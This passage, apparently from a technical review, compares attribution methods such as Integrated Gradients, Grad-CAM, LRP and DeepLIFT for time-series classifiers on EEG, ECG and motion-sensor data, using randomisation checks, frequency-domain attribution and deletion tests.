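where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, so the index treats them as very different, which counts as a pass. Gradients of ReLU networks behave much like noise, so their good results may partly reflect this.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the first layer of an activity classifier gives the gyroscope channels a weight of zero, no change to the later layers can make the network respond to the gyroscope, so a faithful map must give it a score of zero before and after randomisation. Shortcut connections have a similar effect. In one image network that uses them, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were clearly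 correlated, so the maps should have been similar too.

The ranking of methods also changed with the type of test. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient, input times gradient or IG. Binder and colleagues accept that an attribution method must depend on the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised.

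In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute some of the failures to the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so trained and random networks may both respond mainly to it, and their maps can look alike even if the method is faithful to each network. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. On these images, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks, and highlighted the correct object for each task.

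Sensor windows can resemble the plain digits. If a window contains one burst of movement and is otherwise still, almost any network will respond to the burst, so a map that stays similar after the model is randomised is weak evidence against the method. A window with several events, only one of which determines the label, is a better test.

### Brain signals with a known source

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, combined randomisation with known answers. They found 33 EEG studies in the literature that had used a method to explain a neural network. The plain gradient was the most common method.

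Their simulated signals start at chosen points inside a model of the head and spread to 62 electrodes on the scalp. Each window lasts one second and contains 250 readings per channel. Three tasks tested different kinds of evidence:

- **Moment.** The signal is a short rise or dip in voltage, like the brain's response to a sudden event. Two of the four classes have a rise, centred at about 60 or 900 milliseconds. The other two have a dip at about 500 milliseconds, and differ in where in the brain it starts.
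- **Frequency.** Each of four classes has a burst of oscillation in a different band: 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 cycles a second. The burst lasts 400 to 600 milliseconds.
- **Scalp location.** The signal starts in the left half of the brain for one class and in the right half for the other.

The researchers added simulated brain and sensor noise at five levels. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −3.5 decibels, where the noise has about twice the power of the signal, to −23 decibels, where it has about 200 times the power. They trained one network for each task and noise level, and the table shows the accuracy of each.

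| Signal-to-noise ratio | Moment (chance 25%) | Frequency (chance 25%) | Scalp location (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 dB | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 dB | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| −19 dB | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| −23 dB | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |

They compared twelve methods: the plain gradient, input times gradient, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, LRP, DeepLIFT, FullGrad, Grad-CAM and four relatives of Grad-CAM. For the first two tasks, they measured what share of a map's total score fell within the true signal. In the scalp location task, every source reaches all the electrodes to some degree, so they used cosine similarity to compare the pattern of scores across the electrodes with the true pattern. They then repeated the maps with shuffled labels and with random weights, and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals.

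The table summarises the results for eight of the methods. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to calculate Grad-CAM's weights. ScoreCAM instead sets the weights by masking the input and running the network again.

| Method | Finding the moment | Matching the scalp pattern | Maps after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Good | Changed |
| LRP and input times gradient | Close behind | Good | Changed |
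| Grad-CAM | Among the worst | Among the best, except in heavy noise | Changed |
| ScoreCAM | Among the worst | Among the best | Mostly stayed similar |
| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Good | Stayed similar |
| Plain gradient | Good | Good | Stayed similar |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Among the worst | Stayed similar |

DeepLIFT was the most consistent method across the three tasks, and the researchers recommend it or LRP for general use on EEG.

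Grad-CAM's timing is poor because of the network's design. Pooling halves the time resolution four times, so positions in the last temporal layer are 16 readings (64 milliseconds) apart. Going by the published layer sizes, each position also depends on 140 readings (560 milliseconds), more than half the window, while the rise or dip lasts only 50 to 100 milliseconds.

Grad-CAM could score electrodes only because this network filters each channel separately and combines the channels late. Many EEG networks combine them in an early layer, and Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that Grad-CAM cannot rank electrodes in those networks. Grad-CAM's match with the scalp pattern also worsened faster than that of other methods once the ratio fell below −19 decibels. The network's falling accuracy may explain part of that decline.

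ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM++ produced maps that matched the true scalp pattern well, but the maps looked much the same when the network had random weights. Matching the true pattern therefore did not show that the maps reflected what the network had learned, which is why the study needed both kinds of test.

The failure of the plain gradient is harder to interpret, because the method passed the same kind of test on photographs. It may have failed partly because its maps lost their signs. The researchers used the software package Captum for some of the methods, and its function for the plain gradient returns absolute values by default. Two unrelated maps of absolute values can correlate simply because both are larger in the middle of the window than at the edges. Random signs would remove this correlation, which would help input times gradient pass the test if its maps kept their signs. The study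 does not show whether the failure comes from the absolute values or from the gradient itself. Until that is known, a map of absolute gradients for EEG needs to be compared with one from a random network.

The correct answer in the frequency task marks when the burst occurs but not its frequency, which a map over time steps and electrodes cannot show. The task therefore tests less than its name suggests. The burst also fills about half the window, so even a uniform map would put about half its score in the right place. This probably helps explain why most methods did well on it.

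### What this implies for Integrated Gradients

The study did not test Integrated Gradients. One figure caption expands IxG as "integrated gradient", but the formula and the rest of the text show that it means input times gradient.

IG and input times gradient are nevertheless identical for a ReLU network with no bias terms when the IG baseline is zero. In such a network, multiplying every value in the window by a positive number multiplies each class score by the same number, so the gradients are the same all along the path from the baseline to the input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that DeepLIFT and a common form of LRP also reduce to input times gradient for these networks.

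Real networks usually have biases, so the equality is only approximate. Even so, it makes it likely that signed IG scores with a zero baseline would have been close to the three most reliable methods here. We can't tell from these results whether IG would have done better or worse than DeepLIFT, how it would have behaved with another baseline, or whether absolute IG scores would have passed. The evaluation of the compensated version of IG for EEG doesn't answer these questions either, because it used Shapley sampling as the standard instead of a known signal.

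### Why a rhythm has no place on a map over time

In many sensor recordings, the evidence is a rhythm. A doctor reading an EEG looks for activity in certain frequency bands, and an engineer looks for the frequency at which a damaged bearing vibrates. A sine wave shows what happens to this kind of evidence in an attribution map.

Suppose the input is $A\sin(2\pi f\tau)$, where A is the amplitude, f the frequency and τ the time in seconds. The network has one filter that lets through only frequencies near f and multiplies them by b. It then applies a ReLU and averages the result over the T readings in the window. The ReLU sets the negative half of each cycle to zero, and the average over a full cycle is then the amplitude divided by π, so the output is $Ab/\pi$.

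The gradient at each reading is itself a sine wave in step with the input, because a reading affects the output only through the positive parts of the filtered signal. With a baseline of zero, IG multiplies the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}(\tau) = \frac{2Ab}{\pi T}\sin^2(2\pi f\tau) = \frac{Ab}{\pi T}\big(1 - \cos(4\pi f\tau)\big)$$

The scores are highest at every crest and trough and zero wherever the wave crosses zero, even though the spacing of the crossings defines the rhythm just as well as the spacing of the crests. The map has 20 identical bumps a second for a rhythm of 10 cycles a second, and 24 for a rhythm of 12. A viewer would struggle to tell the two maps apart. The scores add up to the correct total of $Ab/\pi$, but none of them is assigned to a frequency.

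The bumps would look the same if the classes differed in amplitude rather than frequency, so a user cannot tell from the map whether the network recognised a fast rhythm or a strong one.

In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) studied this problem on simulated series. They call frequency and trend "latent" features because no particular stretch of the series contains them. IG, DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME all failed to give useful maps when these features determined the class.

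An extended version of the study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), used ten simulated datasets and six networks. In four of the datasets, the class depended on whether a short pattern was present. In the other six, the series were sums of sine waves, and the class depended on frequency, phase (how far a wave is shifted in time) or amplitude. The maps were again hard to interpret for these three features. The table shows the average accuracy of four of the networks.

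| Network | Short pattern | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4% | 97.5% | 51.6% | 99.8% |
| LSTM with attention over the inputs | 93.1% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 62.2% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 74.4% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

Poor classification explains only part of the failure. The ordinary LSTM was close to chance on phase, so no map of it could have shown how to recognise phase. But the convolutional networks recognised frequency, phase and amplitude far better than they recognised the short patterns.

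The scores may still be correct when they don't help the user. In the sine wave example, the IG scores divide the output exactly as the method's definition requires, but the user can't get the answer they need from them. The researchers recommend trying several methods and looking at the maps first. A single highlighted stretch suggests that the network uses a short pattern. For maps that make no sense, the researchers suggest finding a similar series from the other class and plotting the two together. In their examples, this made differences in amplitude and phase easy to see.

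### Attribution after a Fourier transform

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the inverse transform adds the waves back together. We can therefore put an inverse transform in front of a trained network and use the waves as inputs. The combined model gives the same output as the original network and needs no retraining, but an attribution method can now score frequencies instead of time steps.

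For IG, let $\bar g_t$ be the average gradient at reading t along the path, and let $x^{(k)}_t$ be the part of that reading that belongs to frequency k. With a baseline of zero, the score of frequency k is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_t x^{(k)}_t\,\bar g_t$$

Take four readings, [2, 0, 2, 0], and a model that outputs $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 = 4$. Its gradients are [1, −1, 1, −1]. The signal is the sum of a constant level and a fast alternation:

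| Part of the signal | Readings | Multiplied by the gradients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | [1, 1, 1, 1] | [1, −1, 1, −1] | 0 |
| Fast alternation | [1, −1, 1, −1] | [1, 1, 1, 1] | 4 |
| Whole signal | [2, 0, 2, 0] | [2, 0, 2, 0] | 4 |

The last row contains the ordinary IG scores. They are positive for the first and third readings and zero for the second and fourth, although raising either of the latter would lower the output. The scores for the two parts show directly that the model's output depends on the alternation and not on the constant level.

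Kechris and colleagues derived this version of IG, including for the complex numbers that software uses to represent waves, and showed that completeness still holds. They demonstrated it on the small network they had built by hand, where one filter passes frequencies below 2.5 cycles a second and the other passes higher ones. For two example signals at 1 and 4 cycles a second, ordinary IG gave a pattern that repeated over time, while the new version assigned the score to the correct frequency.

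The method adds little computation to IG. The straight path from the baseline to the window is the same whether we describe it in readings or in waves, so the gradients from an ordinary IG calculation are enough. With several channels, we can transform each one separately and get a score for each frequency in each channel.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues had already used an inverse transform this way for LRP in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023), which also describes how to combine it with other attribution methods. The calculation divides each reading's score by the reading, transforms the ratios and multiplies the results by the waves. For IG with a baseline of zero, the ratio is the average gradient, so the two approaches give the same map except where readings are so close to zero that the division becomes unstable. The ratio has no such meaning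 for Grad-CAM, whose scores are not products of readings and gradients.

Scoring frequencies also helps with the choice of baseline. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that the absence of a feature is poorly defined for time series. For a frequency, zero amplitude means that the rhythm is absent. An engineer can also keep gravity in an accelerometer's baseline by removing everything except the constant level, which is the same as using each channel's mean as the baseline.

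Frequency scores still don't isolate phase, because the score for each frequency combines the effects of the wave's amplitude and its position in time. If a network distinguishes two movements by whether the arm swings before or after the leg, the scores would identify the swing frequency as important, but not the delay between the limbs.

A transform of the whole window also doesn't show when a rhythm occurred. A common compromise is to cut the window into pieces and transform each one, which gives a map over time and frequency. Shorter pieces give better timing but coarser frequencies, because the spacing between frequencies is one divided by the length of the piece. The spacing is 0.39 cycles a second for a whole 2.56-second phone window, but 1.56 if the window is cut into four pieces, which is too coarse to tell 1.8 steps a second from 2.2.

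### Results on heart and brain recordings

Kechris and colleagues applied their method to a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In one window the estimate was off by 0.9 beats a minute, and the highest scores were at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, the error was 26.8 beats a minute and the scores were on frequencies unrelated to the heart. A user could take scores like those in the second window as a warning that the network has mistaken movement for a pulse, but two windows are too few to tell how often such a warning would appear.

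Removing the top-scoring 3% of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats a minute on average, while removing the top-scoring 3% of time steps changed it by only 10. This comparison favours frequencies whatever the quality of the scores, because a steady pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over all the time steps. Removing the strongest 3% of frequencies, chosen without using the network, would have been a useful control.

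For a network that detects epileptic seizures, Kechris and colleagues used a different transform, independent component analysis, which separates the mixed signals at the electrodes into statistically independent sources. In the recording they show, the source with most of the seizure activity scored highest, and the sources with muscle interference scored close to zero. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when keeping only a random source.

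No transform was best on every dataset. Kechris and colleagues compared two versions of their method with TIMING, a variant of IG that keeps random segments of the window in place, on five public datasets. They replaced the readings each method scored highest and measured how far the output moved. When they used averages as replacements, the output moved more for the Fourier version than for TIMING on two datasets and less on the other three. On the activity dataset PAM, it moved 0.21 for the Fourier version and 0.46 for TIMING. They warn that a badly chosen transform can produce a clean but misleading map.

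### Masks over frequencies

Instead of using gradients, several methods search for a small set of frequencies that is enough to preserve the network's output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, object to the older practice of replacing one frequency band at a time with noise. Bands in EEG can depend on each other, so testing them separately misses their joint effect, and the noise may produce signals unlike any the network has met. Their method learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every frequency at once:

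$$\hat x_k = m_k x_k + (1 - m_k) r_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the original wave at frequency k, $m_k$ is its weight and $r_k$ is a replacement. A second small network learns replacements that resemble recordings from the most similar person in the training data. The method replaces as much of the signal as it can while keeping the network's output as close as possible to its original output. A weight near 1 marks a frequency that the output seems to depend on.

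*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to maps over time and frequency. Its method, XACT, learns one mask for each window and favours masks that are small and smooth. The paper compares XACT with LRP and with FreqRISE, which tries 10,000 random masks and averages them, weighted by the network's output.

One test used the tones of a telephone keypad, where each of 12 keys has its own pair of frequencies. A key's pair sounded in one of ten time slots, together with noise and up to four irrelevant tones. The correct answer was two of the map's 330 cells. Averaged over the test windows, 97% of the two highest-scoring cells were correct for XACT, 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for LRP. The comparison did not include IG.

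The advantage did not carry over to real sleep EEG. The researchers restored the highest-scored parts of each recording step by step and measured the average probability the network gave to the correct sleep stage. FreqRISE scored 0.92, LRP 0.76 and XACT 0.72. XACT's maps were the most concentrated, and LRP's changed least under slight disturbances to the input.

The high score for FreqRISE should be interpreted with some caution. The probability of the correct stage quickly reached 0.95 with only part of the signal restored, although the network is right only 80% of the time on complete recordings. FreqRISE selects masks in much the same way as this test scores them, so the signals it found may push the network towards a label without being the evidence the network normally uses.

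Maps over frequencies need the randomisation test as much as maps over time do. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applied it to attributions over wavelets, which are short waves located in both time and frequency or, for images, in both position and scale. As more layers of the network became random, the maps correlated less with the originals. The test used 1,000 photographs, so it does not show how the method behaves on sensor recordings.

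## Deletion tests on recorded signals

Tests with planted signals or random weights can expose a bad attribution method, but they can't show whether a map is right for an ordinary network and a real recording, because nobody knows which readings the network used. A deletion test checks the map by replacing readings in the recording and measuring how the network's output changes. If the scores are right, replacing the highest-scoring readings should change the output quickly, and replacing the lowest-scoring ones should hardly change it.

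### Two orders, two curves

Researchers borrowed the procedure from image classification. For a window of sensor data it has five steps:

1. Divide the window into single readings or short blocks and rank them by attribution score.
2. Replace the top-ranked block with uninformative values, run the network again and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
3. Replace the next block as well and continue down the ranking. The recorded probabilities form a curve.
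4. Return to the original window and repeat the process from the bottom of the ranking upwards.
5. Compare the two curves.

For example, a window might have eight blocks, of which each order replaces four:

| Blocks replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Least relevant first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The wide gap between the curves suggests that the map ranked the blocks well.

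Many studies have used only the "most relevant first" curve. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, object that this curve can look good for the wrong reason. An unsuitable replacement for the deleted readings can send the probability from 1 to 0 whatever the ranking, and this is visible only when the "least relevant first" curve is plotted and collapses too. A random ranking also produces a falling curve, which can seem plausible when there is nothing to compare it with. A map that ranks the readings backwards looks merely poor on the single curve, although reversing the ranking would make it useful. An average over many windows can also hide that a method works for one class and fails for another.

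Recent studies take some of these precautions. Xie and colleagues score AnchorMoE by the difference between the two orders, and *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes random and reversed rankings as controls.

### What to put in place of a reading

A network has no input that means "missing", so the tester has to replace the deleted samples with something, such as zeros, the mean, noise or neighbouring values. Suppose a network recognises lying down by a nearly flat signal. Replacing the footfalls in a walking window with the channel's mean flattens the window, and the probability of "walking" may fall because the window now resembles lying down. Random noise adds a fast jitter that no human movement produces. In both cases the output can change because the altered window is unfamiliar or misleading, and the test would wrongly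 count that change as evidence for the map.

The same problem arises inside a network. The classifier in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* describes each stretch of the signal by its shares of several learned patterns. Replacing the shares with zeros gives the classifier an input it never receives in normal use, because shares add up to 1. The study therefore also tests replacing them with equal shares and with the average shares from the training data.

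One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-scored readings from the training data too and trains a new network on what is left. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, reject it because the new network may use different evidence from the network they want to explain. If the accelerometer and gyroscope duplicate each other, a network retrained without the accelerometer can learn to use the gyroscope. Its accuracy then stays high even if the original network depended entirely on the accelerometer.

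Xie and colleagues' other measure, the accuracy of a classifier retrained on the top 20% of time steps, has a similar limit. High accuracy shows that those time steps contain enough information to classify the window, but not that the original classifier used them.

### Training the network on the same noise

Turbé and colleagues instead trained their networks on series containing the same kind of noise that they later used in the deletion test. During training, they replaced between 0 and 80% of each series, in blocks of one to seven time steps, with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

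The match is good but not perfect, because the training noise fell in random places, whereas the test puts noise where the map's scores are highest, such as over the tall spike of a heartbeat. The approach also probably changes what the network relies on, because often losing part of the input during training encourages it to use more of the readings. And as Šimić and colleagues point out, nobody can use the approach to choose an attribution method for a network that is already trained.

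For a window X with some readings replaced, written X̄, Turbé and colleagues measure the relative fall in the class probability S:

$$\tilde S = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

They plot this fall against the share of readings replaced and take the area under the curve, so a larger area is better. They replace only readings with positive scores, which leaves evidence against the class in place.

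They tested three networks on three datasets. The first dataset is synthetic, with windows of 500 time steps and six channels. Every channel contains a slow wave, and two random channels also contain a burst of 100 time steps at a frequency between 10 and 50 cycles a second. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60, so the network has to combine evidence from two channels. Some of the other channels contain square waves as distractors.

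The second dataset has 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs, of which 1,857 show right bundle branch block, a condition in which the signal that makes the right side of the heart contract arrives late. Turbé and colleagues reduced each recording to one average heartbeat per lead. The third, Ford A, contains single-channel recordings from a car subsystem, some with a fault.

The table gives the area for the two multichannel datasets. DeepLIFT SHAP and Gradient SHAP are gradient-based methods that average over several baselines. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to altered copies of the window, much as LIME does.

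| Method | Synthetic: LSTM | Synthetic: convolutional | Synthetic: transformer | ECG: LSTM | ECG: convolutional | ECG: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
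| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random ranking | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Including Ford A, there were nine combinations of network and dataset, and Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of them. IG, whose baseline was the average training signal or something close to it, beat the random ranking in all nine and came second on every LSTM. KernelSHAP was close to the random ranking, and slightly worse than it in four combinations. Turbé and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

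The areas can be compared only within a column. A random ranking scored 0.407 for the transformer on the synthetic data, so a map that scored 0.4 there would be useless, while the same score for the convolutional network on ECGs would be the second best in its column.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the size of a score predicts the size of its effect. If it does, replacing a group of readings that holds 10% of the total positive score should cause about 10% of the total fall in probability. This did not hold for any of the methods, so the researchers advise reading the scores as a ranking.

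This is less damning than it sounds, at least for IG, because completeness doesn't guarantee that an input's score matches the effect of removing that input. A score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean "10% of the decision". In the a·g model from earlier, where the output is an accelerometer reading times a gyroscope reading, IG gives each reading half of the output, but setting either one to zero removes all of it.

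The ECG maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on a single lead, although doctors' criteria for this condition involve several. A hospital would want to know that before using the network on recordings where that lead might be loose.

### Twenty-three replacement rules

Šimić and colleagues left the trained networks unchanged and varied the values that replaced the deleted ones. They used five types of network: two convolutional ones (ResNet and Inception), an LSTM, a transformer and a simple fully connected network. The five public datasets were two sets of engine recordings (Ford A and Ford B), two of fetal ECGs, and Wafer, which contains sensor data from semiconductor production with few faulty examples. For each network type and dataset, they trained 30 networks and kept the five best. They then tested 12 attribution methods, including a random ranking, with 23 replacement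 rules and block lengths of 2.5% and 10% of the series. Each deletion order replaced half of the series.

They wanted an index that is high only if a map separates relevant from irrelevant blocks by a wide margin and does so consistently. The size of the separation in one window is

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i)}{\sum_{i=2}^{n} w_i} \qquad\qquad w_i = \Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

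$M_i$ and $L_i$ are the probabilities at point i on the "most relevant first" and "least relevant first" curves, and point 1 is the untouched window. The weights $w_i$ shrink quickly, so the first few replacements count most. In the example with eight blocks, n is 5 and the weights after the first point are 0.512, 0.216, 0.064 and 0.008. The gaps between the curves are 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and their weighted average is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Identical curves give 0, and a reversed ranking gives a negative value.

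Consistency (PES) is the share of windows with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. The index, called the Consistency-Magnitude-Index or CMI, is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{2}{1/|\mathrm{DDS}| + 1/|\mathrm{PES}|}$$

DDS here is the average over all windows. If DDS and PES have opposite signs, the index is zero. The harmonic mean is low when either part is low. For example, a tiny separation of 0.05 that is in the right direction in 95% of windows has a consistency of 0.9 but a CMI of only 0.09.

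Because the formula uses absolute values, a method that consistently ranks the readings backwards also gets a high index. Šimić and colleagues accept this because a user can reverse such a ranking. But users can only do this if they know the ranking is backwards, so the sign of DDS needs to be reported next to the index.

As a check, they computed the index for a ResNet with and without training on Ford A. The highest value was 0.45 for the trained network and 0.006 for the untrained one. An untrained network's output probably hardly changes whichever part of the signal is replaced, so the check shows that the index stays near zero when there is no separation to measure. It is only weak evidence of how well the index distinguishes good maps from mediocre ones.

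Each replacement rule gives its own ranking of the methods. To combine the rankings, the researchers weight each rule by the square of the highest index that any method reached with it. In their made-up example, with random noise as the replacement, feature ablation comes first at 0.049 and IG second at 0.045. With the mean of the series, IG comes first at 0.451 and feature ablation third at 0.310. The weights are 0.0024 and 0.203, so the combined ranking depends almost entirely on the results with the mean, and IG comes first.

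### Which methods came first

The table shows average ranks on the two convolutional networks, over all five datasets and both block lengths. A rank of 1 is best.

| Method | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Input times gradient | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 5.1 | 2.3 |
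| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Deconvolution | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Plain gradient | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| LIME | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Random ranking | 11.9 | 11.4 |

Grad-CAM doesn't apply to the other three types of network. IG came second to feature ablation on the LSTM and the transformer, and close behind DeepLIFT and input times gradient on the fully connected network. DeepLIFT did very badly on the transformer, with an average rank of 8.1 out of 10.

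Methods can differ much more than their ranks suggest. On Ford A with a ResNet and the most suitable rule, the index was 0.451 for feature ablation, 0.311 for Grad-CAM and 0.222 for IG. IG was rated "good" even though its separation was about half that of the best method.

However, feature ablation has a built-in advantage in this test because it scores readings by replacing them, which is almost what the test itself does. Šimić and colleagues used the software's default settings, under which feature ablation replaces readings with zero. Replacing readings with zero is also one of the most heavily weighted rules in the test.

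By default, KernelSHAP and LIME get only a few dozen altered copies of the window to estimate the separate effects of more than a hundred readings. Their low ranks are a good reason not to use them this way, but don't show that they would fail with more copies, or with fewer and longer segments to score.

### Which rule worked best

On average across all the results, three rules did best: zero, the mean of the series, and a Laplace filter, which replaces each reading with a measure of how sharply the signal bends there. Zero and the mean have identical results wherever the published tables list both, presumably because each series was already centred on zero, so they are effectively one rule. Smoothing did worst, since it leaves the main shape of the signal intact.

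No rule was best everywhere. The table gives the rule that allowed the highest index in nine cases, all with short blocks.

| Data | Network | Most suitable replacement | Highest CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford A | ResNet | Straight line between the neighbours | 0.453 |
| Ford B | ResNet | Mean of the block itself | 0.526 |
| Wafer | ResNet | Laplace filter | 0.460 |
| Fetal ECG 2 | ResNet | The stretch just before the block | 0.718 |
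| Fetal ECG 1 | ResNet | The stretch just before the block | 0.813 |
| Fetal ECG 1 | Inception | Zero or the mean | 0.716 |
| Fetal ECG 1 | LSTM | Readings from both sides of the block | 0.772 |
| Fetal ECG 1 | Transformer | Zero or the mean | 0.773 |
| Fetal ECG 1 | Fully connected | Half signal, half noise | 0.834 |

The last five rows use the same recordings, so the right replacement depends on what each network learned to detect as well as on the data. The best rule also differed between classes. On Ford A, the rules ranked in a different order for engines with a fault than for engines without one. Baer and colleagues examine such class effects on synthetic series.

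Some results cast doubt on the index as a measure of a rule's quality. Šimić and colleagues included two rules as examples of bad replacements, which set readings to plus or minus 100 times the largest value in the series. These rules could still produce high index values on the fully connected network. The researchers suspect that the extreme values triggered a spurious pattern the networks had learned, but they didn't confirm it. A wide gap between the curves evidently doesn't guarantee that the altered signals were meaningful inputs for the network.

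### One channel and averaged blocks

All five datasets in the main comparison have a single channel, so Grad-CAM's usual lack of channel scores does not lower its rank. Its high rank is good evidence that it finds relevant stretches of time, but the comparison does not test whether it can identify the relevant sensors.

The test also averaged the scores within each block before ranking. In a series of 500 readings, a block of 2.5% is about 12 readings long and a block of 10% is 50. Averaging over blocks this long hides the blur in a Grad-CAM map and lets positive and negative scores in a finer map cancel. Grad-CAM overtook feature ablation when the blocks were longer. Someone who needs to know whether a network used a spike three readings long can't rely on this ranking.

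Šimić and colleagues report one multichannel example separately. An accelerometer on the right hand recorded three axes while people walked, ran, sawed or imitated an epileptic seizure. The researchers cut each channel into its own blocks, ranked the blocks across all three channels, and used five replacement rules. Input times gradient came first and DeepLIFT second, so IG, which was also tested, ranked third at best. Feature ablation also lost its lead. Grad-CAM had done very well on one channel but was incompatible with this network, so it remains untested on three.

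The winning method's maps put most of the weight on rapid swings of the y-axis for seizures and of the x-axis for sawing. That is plausible, but the result comes from one network on one dataset. It mainly shows that a ranking of methods on single-channel data may not hold for multichannel data.

### Tests with several channels

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (*Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, 2024) applied Turbé and colleagues' test to networks that had not seen noise during training, using the same synthetic data with two irrelevant channels added. The test failed on these networks. For the transformer, nine attribution methods scored between 0.439 and 0.463, about the same as a random ranking (0.444). As noise replaced more of the readings in each window, the networks assigned every window to the same class, regardless of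 which readings had been replaced.

This confirms Turbé and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar noise. Serramazza and colleagues solved the problem without special training by using up to six rules for replacing deleted values: zero, two kinds of mean and three kinds of noise. They discarded any rule under which the attribution methods didn't beat a random ranking by at least 15%, and averaged the results from the rest. On the synthetic data, only zero and the means met this threshold. On the transformer, feature ablation then scored 0.619, IG 0.460 and a random ranking 0.433. On a ResNet, the scores were 0.607, 0.586 and 0.321 respectively.

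Discarding rules in this way can mislead the tester, and so can weighting them by the best index, as Šimić and colleagues do. If all of a network's maps were bad, no rule would separate the readings well, and the tester would wrongly blame the rules.

The positions of the synthetic signals are known, so the researchers could check the deletion scores against them. dCAM, the method that reorders channels to get a score for each, located the signals far better than any other method on its network, with an average precision of 0.396, compared with 0.154 for feature ablation and 0.052 for a random map. Yet its deletion score was 0.393, practically the same as the 0.391 for a random ranking. On a combined score that also counts the "least relevant first" curve, dCAM again ranked first. How good a method appears can therefore depend heavily on whether the score uses one curve or both.

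The real recordings came from three sources: an accelerometer worn during jumps (three channels), body positions extracted from video of a weightlifting exercise (eight channels), and Turbé and colleagues' ECGs (twelve channels). The table shows the deletion scores when the methods scored every reading separately.

| Recording | Network | SHAP | IG | Feature ablation | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
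| Jumps | Transformer | 0.777 | 0.683 | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| Jumps | ResNet | 0.648 | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.365 |
| Weightlifting | Transformer | 0.754 | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.402 |
| Weightlifting | ResNet | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.534 | 0.440 |
| ECG | Transformer | 0.472 | 0.566 | 0.436 | 0.077 |
| ECG | ResNet | 0.482 | 0.416 | 0.356 | 0.173 |

IG beat feature ablation in all six rows, but the order was reversed in Šimić and colleagues' main comparison. The plain gradient was sometimes worse than random, as with the ResNet on jumps (0.261).

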